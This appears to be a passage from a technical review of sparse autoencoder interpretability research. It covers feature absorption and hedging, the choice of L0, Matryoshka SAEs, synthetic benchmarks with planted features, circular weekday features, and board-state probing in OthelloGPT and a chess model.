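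To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of features that later got their own latents, the old latents' decoder directions should have lost those parts. They therefore measured how much the old latents' decoder directions differed between the two SAEs along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the difference along random directions.

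On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the score was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and still above zero at 65,536. Hedging would produce this pattern, but the random directions are a weak comparison because both the new latents and any drift in the old ones probably align with directions in which activations vary a lot. That would give a positive score even without hedging.

One added latent responded to stylesheet files in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most of its direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such files. Here the old latent does seem to have contained part of a related, more specific feature.

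### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few are allowed to be active at once. Suppose each input in the animal example can activate only one latent. The true dictionary then leaves a squared error of 1 on every dog, while the absorbed dictionary reconstructs every input exactly.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tested this on synthetic data with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on an average input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all of them. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. That last SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the true dictionary would look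 worse.

The proof shows why training moves away from the true dictionary. Suppose some inputs contain features i and j, but the limit allows latent i to be active and not latent j. Tilting latent i's direction towards feature j by a small ε reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to ε, because the latent now captures a little of the missing feature. On all other inputs, the error rises only in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore always reduces the average error, so the true dictionary is not even a local minimum.

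The proof does not explain all the experimental results. It assumes an SAE without constant terms, and it predicts a positive tilt whenever two features can occur together in this way. But in a smaller test with five features, the trained SAEs did not mix uncorrelated features, and they mixed negatively correlated features with a negative sign. This is probably because trained SAEs have constant terms, which can account for a feature's average contribution, leaving only the correlations to cause mixing.

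If the L0 limit is too low early in training, raising it later may not correct the latents. SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training recovered the features, but those whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of it. When many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions overlap, and in the synthetic data the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that read labelled properties from a few latents also did best near that L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the published SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

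The figure of 200 is uncertain. The overlap curve for one Gemma layer was almost flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. They also saw signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. In the first-letter experiment, Gemma Scope SAEs had their cleanest letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 100, depending on the layer. Those SAEs used a different design and the task was narrower, but the two results do not identify a single correct L0 for the model.

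### Nested dictionaries as a repair

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced to counter absorption, add up the reconstruction errors of all their nested dictionaries in a single loss.

The animal example shows both how this helps and where it falls short. Let the inner dictionary contain one latent and the full dictionary two. If half of all animals were dogs, an absorbed dictionary could avoid any extra cost by putting its dog latent first, so suppose instead that dogs make up a fifth of animals. The inner dictionary's average squared error then depends on its one latent as follows:

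| The inner latent | Inner error |
|---|---|
| Animal latent that is silent on dogs (absorption) | 0.20 |
| Animal latent that is active on all animals | 0.10 |
| Best mixture of animal and dog (hedging) | 0.076 |

With the inner error included, absorption has a higher loss than the true code, but the mixture has a lower loss than either. Chanin and colleagues also point out in *Feature Hedging* that the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE hedge, mixing correlated features into one latent, because they are narrow SAEs.

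Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption. Bussmann and colleagues trained them on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three.

In a small model trained on children's stories, absorption also developed as ordinary SAEs grew. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still activated on the name.

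The measured drawbacks were modest. Explained variance fell from 72% to 70% at an L0 of 40, and training took about 50% longer. Lower explained variance does not by itself make the dictionary worse, since absorption is one way an SAE improves its reconstruction at a fixed L0. Hedging is a more serious drawback, and the absorption rate does not measure it.

Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner dictionaries' errors less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner error gave an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma, they gave each nested dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAEs beat ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, including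 one that tests how well a few latents predict labelled properties, though higher inner weights did better on another benchmark. They showed that one weight cannot always balance every feature, because the right value depends on how often the features occur together.

Other researchers have also changed the objective. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to penalties that score each input separately, and adds a term that encourages latents to behave consistently across inputs. It reports less absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Tree SAE* (2026) instead tries to learn the hierarchy of features explicitly. Both methods assume that a model's features are organised in a particular way, and a dictionary that fits this assumption is not evidence that the model's features are organised that way.

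## Synthetic activations with planted features

Because a language model's true features are unknown, researchers test methods on synthetic activations, which they build from features they chose themselves, and check whether a method finds those features. The small examples of absorption and hedging used at most 50 planted features. Larger experiments use thousands, more than the activations have dimensions, and in some the features occur at different frequencies, correlate with one another and form hierarchies.

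### The toy model of superposition

The design goes back to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A small network compresses x into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here h corresponds to an activation, and column i of W is the direction the network learns for feature i. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network receives the features themselves, whereas an SAE receives only activations.

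Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 30% less important than the one before. Without a ReLU, the network represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. With a ReLU, it did the same when features were active most of the time. As features became rarer, the network stored more of them by assigning opposite directions to pairs of features, beginning with the less important ones. With five features in two dimensions, it stored two when features were always active and four, in two opposite pairs, when each was absent 80% of the time. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

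A network with one dimension and two equally important features shows why rarity matters. Let p be the probability that each feature is active. The network can store one feature exactly and replace the other with its average strength, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can give them opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. The expected squared error over all inputs is then p²/3. The second arrangement is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16%. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance, their trained networks also switched abruptly between arrangements.

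The experiment shows that a network can learn superposition when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies this model with equally important features. It distinguishes partial representation, in which directions overlap but the network still drops some features, from full representation, in which the network keeps them all. Under partial representation, scoring a dictionary against every input feature would be unfair, because some of those features never reach the activation.

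The recovery experiments below avoid this problem by leaving out the network. The experimenter draws feature directions at random and adds them up, so the activations are certain to contain every planted feature. But a trained network might arrange its features differently. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that in certain cases the learned W resembles an equiangular tight frame, a set of directions where every pair overlaps by the same small amount, like the three arrows at 120 degrees.

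### An early recovery test

In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge built synthetic activations from 512 features, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. On average, five features were active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers trained ReLU SAEs on these activations and measured recovery by mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which takes each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any learned direction and averages these values over all true features.

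With 512 latents, the SAE recovered the planted directions over a roughly tenfold range of sparsity penalties. Below that range, it could still reconstruct the activations well, but the directions it learned were wrong. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features also recovered nearly all of the features, but the larger ones needed a higher penalty. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had not expected such a simple method to work.

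Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also looked for signs of good settings that would not require ground truth. On the planted data, three signs pointed to roughly the right settings: the point at which some latents stopped activating altogether, a flat region in the loss, and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. The same measurements looked quite different when they trained SAEs on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. Even with more than 100,000 latents, none was permanently inactive, and the MMCS between dictionaries of different sizes never rose above about 0.4. The synthetic data therefore lacked some property of the model's activations that affects SAEs, or the SAEs had trained on too little data, as the researchers also suspected. They drew no firm conclusion about whether they had found the model's features.

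### What recovery scores measure

A random dictionary does not score zero on MMCS, so scores need to be compared with a chance level. The latent closest to a given feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it when there are 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, and about 0.13 when there are 4,096 in 768 dimensions.

MMCS can also score the wrong dictionary higher when there are fewer latents than features. Suppose there are 16,384 nearly perpendicular features and 4,096 latents. A dictionary that perfectly recovers a quarter of the features scores about 0.35, since the rest score only at chance. If each latent instead mixes four features equally, every feature has a cosine of 0.5 with some latent, so the mixed dictionary scores 0.5.

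*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a different score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Despite its name, it averages cosines. It pairs latents with true features one to one to maximize the total absolute cosine, then averages the absolute cosines over the pairs. The number of pairs equals the size of the smaller set. In the example above, the dictionary that recovers a quarter of the features scores 1 and the mixed one scores 0.5.

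Neither score measures whether a latent is active at the right times. The absorbed "animal" latent in the earlier example had a cosine of 1 with the true direction but was inactive on half of all animals. To measure this, researchers need the record of when each planted feature was active. They then calculate the latent's precision P, the share of its activations that occur when the feature is active, and its recall R, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

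| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MMCS | Average cosine between each true feature and the closest latent | Duplicate latents, and mixtures in a narrow dictionary |
| MCC | Average cosine over one-to-one pairs of latents and features | Features or latents left without a partner |
| Uniqueness | Number of different features that are some latent's closest match, divided by the number of latents | How close the matches are |
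| F1 | How well each latent detects its closest feature | Features that are no latent's closest match |

### Thousands of features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made the recovery problem much harder by planting 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension, compared with two in the 2022 test. On average, 20 features were active at a time, independently of one another, and most had strengths close to 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the planted data, so too few latents or too low an L0 could not explain a failure.

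In one version of the data, every feature was active with the same probability, 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.06.

| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three failing SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.67. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With uneven frequencies, all four SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.71, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. Matryoshka recovered somewhat more mid-frequency features but missed some of the most frequent ones.

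In this setting, a dictionary can easily reach an explained variance near 0.7 without containing any of the planted features. In a dictionary of 3,200 random directions unrelated to the planted ones, the direction closest to a given activation has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting the component along that direction removes about 12% of the activation's squared length. After 20 such steps, about 8% is left if each remainder behaves like a new random vector. The random dictionary could therefore explain roughly 90% of the variance if the encoder chose its latents one after another in this way.

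Even when all the true directions are known, it is also difficult to tell which features are active in this setting. If k features of strength 1 are active in d dimensions, their overlaps add random interference to the reading of every other feature, with a standard deviation of about √(k/d), which is 0.45 here. On a typical input, about 40 inactive features would have readings above 1, twice the number of features present. Because of this interference, TopK's latents must often be active on the wrong inputs, despite its 99.9% score for the directions it learned.

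### Why TopK succeeded where the others failed

Korznikov and colleagues argue that TopK succeeded because it allows exactly 20 active latents on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than the softer constraints in the other SAEs. If so, the other SAEs failed because several dictionaries can satisfy their objectives, a form of non-uniqueness. They could also have failed because training did not reach the best score.

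TopK's result shows that the equal-frequency activations contain enough information to determine the features. It also helps to separate the two explanations, at least for BatchTopK. A code with exactly 20 active latents on every input also has 20 on average. If an SAE could choose its codes freely, BatchTopK could therefore copy TopK's dictionary and codes, so its lowest possible error is no higher than TopK's. A trained BatchTopK SAE with a higher error than TopK has therefore not reached its lowest possible error. If the two errors are equal but the dictionaries differ, reconstruction error does not distinguish between the dictionaries.

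The uneven-frequency data look like the second case, since all four SAEs had nearly the same explained variance. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four SAEs on the data from SynthSAEBench, with these results for 20 active latents:

| SAE | Explained variance | MMCS |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

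BatchTopK reconstructed these activations less well than TopK, so it missed a better solution that its sparsity limit allowed. The cause may be its training or its encoder, which has to select latents for a whole batch at once, but non-uniqueness isn't needed to explain the failure. Korznikov and colleagues take these results as further evidence that high explained variance does not guarantee recovery. The absolute values support this, but the SAEs that reconstructed the activations better also recovered the features better.

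The argument does not cover Matryoshka SAEs, which minimise a different loss. For BatchTopK, a more direct test would be to start training from the true directions. If they stayed in place, the problem would be reaching them from a random start. If they moved, the objective or the encoder would be leading training to a different dictionary.

TopK showed no comparable advantage on Gemma 2 2B, where versions with some parts fixed at random values scored nearly as well as the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on the synthetic data was an artefact of that setting. But their tests on Gemma do not measure recovery, so they cannot show how many of the model's features TopK found.

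### SynthSAEBench

Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent, which a language model's features are unlikely to be. SynthSAEBench adds correlation and hierarchy to 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. It generates activations as follows:

1. **Directions.** It draws a random direction of length one for each feature and then adjusts the directions to reduce their overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, ignoring sign.
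2. **Frequencies.** It assigns each feature a probability between 0.4 and 0.0005, falling with the square root of the feature's rank.
3. **Correlation.** For each activation it draws one random number per feature from a normal distribution, with weak correlations between features. A feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold set by its probability.
4. **Hierarchy.** It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, in which every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one child of a parent can be active at a time. The child's strength also rises and falls with the parent's.
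5. **Sum.** It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, adds the results and adds a constant vector.

The hierarchy's restrictions would make many features rarer than intended, so the generator raises their initial probabilities. Each activation has 34 active features on average.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they assume that SAEs on language models are always too narrow. SAEs this narrow should show some hedging. The two authors trained five types of SAE on 200 million activations each, with L0 from 15 to 45 and five random seeds per setting.

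Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Their best F1 was about 0.88, compared with an average of 0.974 for logistic regression probes trained with the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent features. A higher L0 raised the latents' recall and lowered their precision.

Each of these probes applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, as an ordinary SAE encoder does for each latent. An encoder could therefore match the probes on those 4,096 features, so most of the gap must come from how the SAEs learn. Part of the gap may come from the comparison, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned each probe's threshold to give the best F1 but counted a latent as active whenever it was above zero. However, they scored each latent only on the feature it matched best, which favours the SAEs.

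The most surprising result was that Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of all the SAEs tested but poor MCC and F1. These SAEs have no separate encoder. At each of k steps, they select the latent whose direction best matches what remains of the activation and subtract its contribution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, while Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their MCC and F1 fell.

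The calculation with random dictionaries suggests why. Choosing 25 of 4,096 random latents by the same procedure would capture about 70% of the squared length of an unrelated vector in 256 dimensions, but only about 20% in 1,536. In few dimensions, a method that chooses its latents carefully can reconstruct almost anything, so training it to reconstruct accurately does little to make it learn the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise conclude that a more powerful encoder can improve reconstruction by exploiting overlaps between features. But Nelson and colleagues' results with a five-step encoder suggest that more powerful encoders are not always harmful.

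Experiments with planted features have not settled which type of SAE is best either. Matryoshka SAEs came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments and last in those of Korznikov and colleagues on the same synthetic data. The two groups used different recovery scores and training settings. They probably also used dictionaries of different widths, because an SAE with 4,096 latents could hardly reach the MMCS of 0.825 that Korznikov and colleagues report for TopK with 100 active latents, if that average covers all 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also improved the scores of Matryoshka SAEs by changing their training to reduce the number of inactive latents. A trained SAE may therefore score poorly more because of its settings than because of its architecture.

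### Does failure on synthetic data carry over?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test because its synthetic data satisfies, by construction, the SAE assumption that features are directions. They argue that an SAE that fails under these conditions has little hope of working on a real model.

This follows only if the synthetic data are no harder than the model's activations in the respect that caused the failure. Having linear features makes the data easier in one respect, but they could still be harder in others, such as how much the features interfere with each other. The formula √(k/d) gives a rough comparison:

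| Activations | Dimensions | Features active on average | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | 256 | 5 | 0.14 |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 34 | 0.21 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B, if 100 features are active | 2,304 | 100 | 0.21 |

The figure for Gemma is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many features are active in it. Gemma would need about 460 active features to match the interference in Korznikov and colleagues' data, assuming the features have equal strengths and random directions. If the real number is much lower, an SAE could fail on their data because of interference and still do well on Gemma.

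Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features are independent, but argue that a more realistic setting could only be harder. SynthSAEBench is a counterexample. Its features are correlated and hierarchical, yet Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 of 0.88 on it, while they recovered almost none of Korznikov and colleagues' independent features when those had equal frequencies. SynthSAEBench's lower interference probably mattered more than its added structure. By the same rough calculation, even a detector that used a feature's true direction and the best threshold would have an F1 of only about a third on the equal-frequency data.

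SynthSAEBench may be harder than a large model in one respect, because its closest features may overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that they overlap about as much as the closest of a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. In a model with 6,000 or more dimensions, even ten trillion random directions would overlap less than this. The benchmark may also be too easy, because its rarest features are active once in 2,000 activations, whereas a feature for a particular village or chemical compound might be active once in many millions. Recovering every planted feature would therefore not show that an SAE can find much rarer ones.

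Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is SAE architectures and training, not the linear representation hypothesis. Their results support the claim about SAEs, which fall short even when the hypothesis holds. But because the synthetic activations are built from linear features, the results cannot rule out that a language model's features are also not linear.

SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns known from language models, which the paper presents as evidence that its results transfer to them. For example, on both synthetic and language model activations, Matryoshka SAEs produce better latents despite worse reconstruction, and supervised probes beat SAE latents. These similarities make the synthetic data more credible, but they don't show that the number of features, their frequencies and their hierarchies resemble those in a language model. Different generators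 can produce the same pattern, and researchers already knew that hierarchy causes absorption when they built hierarchy into the synthetic data.

The choice of generator can also change which method does best. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths much more variable, ordinary SAEs with a penalty on the sum of strengths had the best MCC, although F1 fell for every type of SAE. Xiao and Wilson found that the best coordinates for training an SAE depended on the coordinates in which they had planted the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how to set such properties to match a language model, and real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include.

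### Features with more than one dimension

All of these experiments assume that each feature has a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) argues that some features need at least two dimensions.

Any two one-dimensional features with different directions span a plane, so a definition of a multidimensional feature has to exclude such pairs. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it separates in either of two ways. It may split into two statistically independent parts, as a feature for place names might split into latitude and longitude. Or it may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which takes up fewer dimensions, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. Any other feature is irreducible, such as one whose points are spread evenly around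 a circle. However we rotate the axes, the first coordinate determines the second except for its sign, so the two are not independent, and no straight line contains more than two of the points.

Real data seldom meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two measures of degree. The first is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations, where mutual information is how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The second is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band.

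An SAE has no single latent for a whole circle, and its sparsity penalty favors splitting the circle into pieces. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius one. An SAE with four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, needs two active latents for most days, and their strengths add up to 1.27 on average. An SAE with one latent per day needs only that day's latent, at strength 1. The seven latents reconstruct the days with a lower average penalty, but the SAE doesn't indicate that they belong together.

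The latents for neighbouring days would have a cosine of 0.62, and this similarity in direction is evidence that they belong together. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped SAE latents with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and looked for irreducible shapes. In GPT-2 they found circles for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, each in the correct order. In Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. They also report intervention experiments in which Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday.

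These circles conflict with only part of the linear representation hypothesis. Activations can still be sums of features if some features can contribute a vector from a plane instead of a multiple of one fixed direction. Engels and colleagues describe their features as linear in this wider sense.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) questions whether the circle of weekdays is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases for early or late times of day shift a weekday's activation towards the previous or the next day, as though the circle tracked time. But in tests on Llama 3.1 8B, stated clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

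Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle in equal steps and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each day and large in between, so the model's response changed in seven steps instead of smoothly. Moving an activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for an event, but moving it the same distance off the circle, in a direction associated with later times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Activations from ordinary web text formed seven clusters, with few activations between them. The model therefore seems to represent the seven days as separate states arranged in a circle.

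This makes the weekdays a weaker example of an irreducible feature. Taken literally, the definition makes seven isolated points a mixture, because if all days are equally common, a line through any two points contains two-sevenths of the cases. But the planted data also lack the structure that the weekdays have. Some groups of features in SynthSAEBench never occur together, but their directions are almost perpendicular, whereas neighbouring weekdays point in similar directions and follow the order of the calendar.

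It would be easy to plant a circular feature but hard to score how well an SAE recovers it. The SAE might represent the circle as seven directions, or as two directions that span the right plane, but MCC assumes that each feature has one true direction to compare with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add such shapes to SynthSAEBench but expect evaluating SAEs on them to be difficult.

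## Trained transformers whose internal variables are partly known

Some trained transformers lie between synthetic activations and ordinary language models, because training determines how their features are arranged but researchers know part of what to look for. If a transformer learns to play a board game, the rules determine the board position after every move, and researchers can look for that position in the activations. They can also build a transformer in which each layer's MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, and check whether a method finds those vectors.

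### Reading the board from SAE latents

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of moves, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, the error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02%, so memorisation alone cannot explain OthelloGPT's accuracy.

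Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are where, so the activations probably contain something equivalent to the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used this to test SAEs on OthelloGPT and a transformer of the same design trained on 16 million human chess games. It defined a board state property as any yes-or-no statement about the position, such as "there is a white knight on f3". One property for each square and type of piece gives 768 properties in chess and 128 in Othello. A program can replay the moves and record which properties are true.

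For each game they trained more than 500 SAEs on activations after the sixth layer, and scored them in two ways:

- **Coverage** takes the best F1 score that any single latent achieves as a detector of each property, and averages these over all properties.
- **Board reconstruction** uses several latents together. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues listed the properties that were true at least 95% of the time when a given latent was active. On another 1,000 games, they predicted a property whenever any latent listed for it was active, and calculated the F1 score of the predicted board.

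The two scores can differ widely. Suppose four latents each detect a different quarter of the positions with a white pawn on e4, with no false positives. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.4. Coverage for this property is therefore 0.4, but the four latents together reconstruct it perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues found many latents for combinations of pieces, such as a pawn on e4 together with a knight on f3.

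The best scores for piece positions were:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The untrained model had the same design but random weights, so its low scores show that the SAEs picked up something the trained models had learned. The linear probes recover nearly all of the board from the activations. The SAE latents together recover most of it, but rarely with one latent per property.

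Some of these numbers are uncertain. In their breakdown by property, Karvonen and colleagues give chess scores of 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, and do not explain the difference. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reused the scoring code and found that it divides the Othello coverage total by 192 properties, including 64 for blank squares that it never scores, so coverage cannot exceed 0.667. If the same code produced the original 0.52, the average over the 128 scored properties is 0.78, and much of the apparent gap between SAEs and probes comes from the scoring.

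### Easy properties and missing ones

A good score can also come from information that has little to do with the board. Early in a chess game most pieces stand on their starting squares, so a token's position in the transcript is enough to guess much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded pieces on their starting squares from the score. This lowered the reconstruction score of an SAE on the chess model's first layer, where probes find very little board information, from 0.52 to 0.01.

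They also scored SAEs on strategic properties in chess, and here the untrained model shows which results mean something:

| Property of the player to move | Untrained model | Trained model | Linear probe, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a queen | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| May still castle | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Is in check | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Has a fork available | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

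The first two columns are reconstruction scores for SAEs. The queen score is almost as high for random weights, probably because queens tend to leave the board as the game goes on and even random weights preserve the move number. The queen score is therefore not evidence that the SAE found a learned feature, but the check score is. The fork score is hard to interpret because even a supervised probe does poorly. The chess model may not represent forks along a direction, in which case missing them would not be a failure of the SAE.

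Despite these problems, the board scores show differences that the usual measures miss. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good when they compared L0 with how well the game model still predicted moves from the reconstructed activations, but the wider SAEs did better on coverage and board reconstruction. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on OthelloGPT, each with an L0 of roughly 180 to 260, and their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Five of the eight came from the earlier study and used activations that were scaled differently, so the SAE type may not explain the whole range.

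The best SAE for Othello may not be the best for a language model, because many of the board's properties are true at once. After 30 moves, 34 of the 64 squares hold a disc, so at least 34 of the 128 properties are true. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports that dictionary features in its Othello model were active far more often than those in language models, and increasingly often as a game progressed. A method that handles many frequent features well could still fail on the rare ones that a language model presumably needs.

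### When the model's variables are not the rule book's

The largest difficulty with a game is that its rules can be stated in several ways. Li and colleagues trained probes to read black, white and empty squares from OthelloGPT. Their linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while small nonlinear networks were wrong on as few as 1.7%, so they concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then reported the experiment described earlier, in which linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were wrong less than 1% of the time.

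A little algebra shows how both results can be true. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

m = sp

is 1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Suppose the activation contains m along one direction and p along another. The colour is s = mp, a product, and a linear probe can only add. If all four combinations of m and p are equally common, neither is correlated with s, and the best-fitting linear probe ignores both and guesses. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. About half of the squares are empty in an average position, so a linear probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of the others would be about 75% accurate. This is almost exactly what Nanda and colleagues measured for black and white.

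In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out that "mine" and "yours" is the more natural code for this task, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. The finding also extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and report that all seven learned the board layout and had similar board features.

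Nanda and colleagues also showed that OthelloGPT uses these directions. They changed a disc's owner by adding the appropriate direction to the activations, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change to the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues scored their SAEs on "mine" and "yours" and used only activations from just before white's moves. At those tokens "mine" always means "white", so a mine/yours code and a white/black code give the same score, and the results cannot show which one a latent follows. The choice of code can affect whether a latent looks polysemantic. One of their chess latents was active for a knight on e2 when black was to move and for a knight on e7 when white was to move. A researcher who thinks in terms of fixed squares would call this latent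 polysemantic, but from the point of view of the player to move, it always means an enemy knight one square in front of the enemy's back row.

Researchers found this mismatch by chance, and there may be others. Nanda and colleagues found that OthelloGPT also represents which discs the latest move flipped, a variable they had not expected. A latent for "just flipped" would do badly on coverage, because most discs of either owner were not flipped on the last move. It could still help with reconstruction, since a disc that has just changed colour always belongs to the player who moved. Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about mid-game, the model often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board. It may be using shortcuts that don't need the complete position. The list of board properties doesn't include such shortcuts,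 so an SAE gets no credit for finding them.

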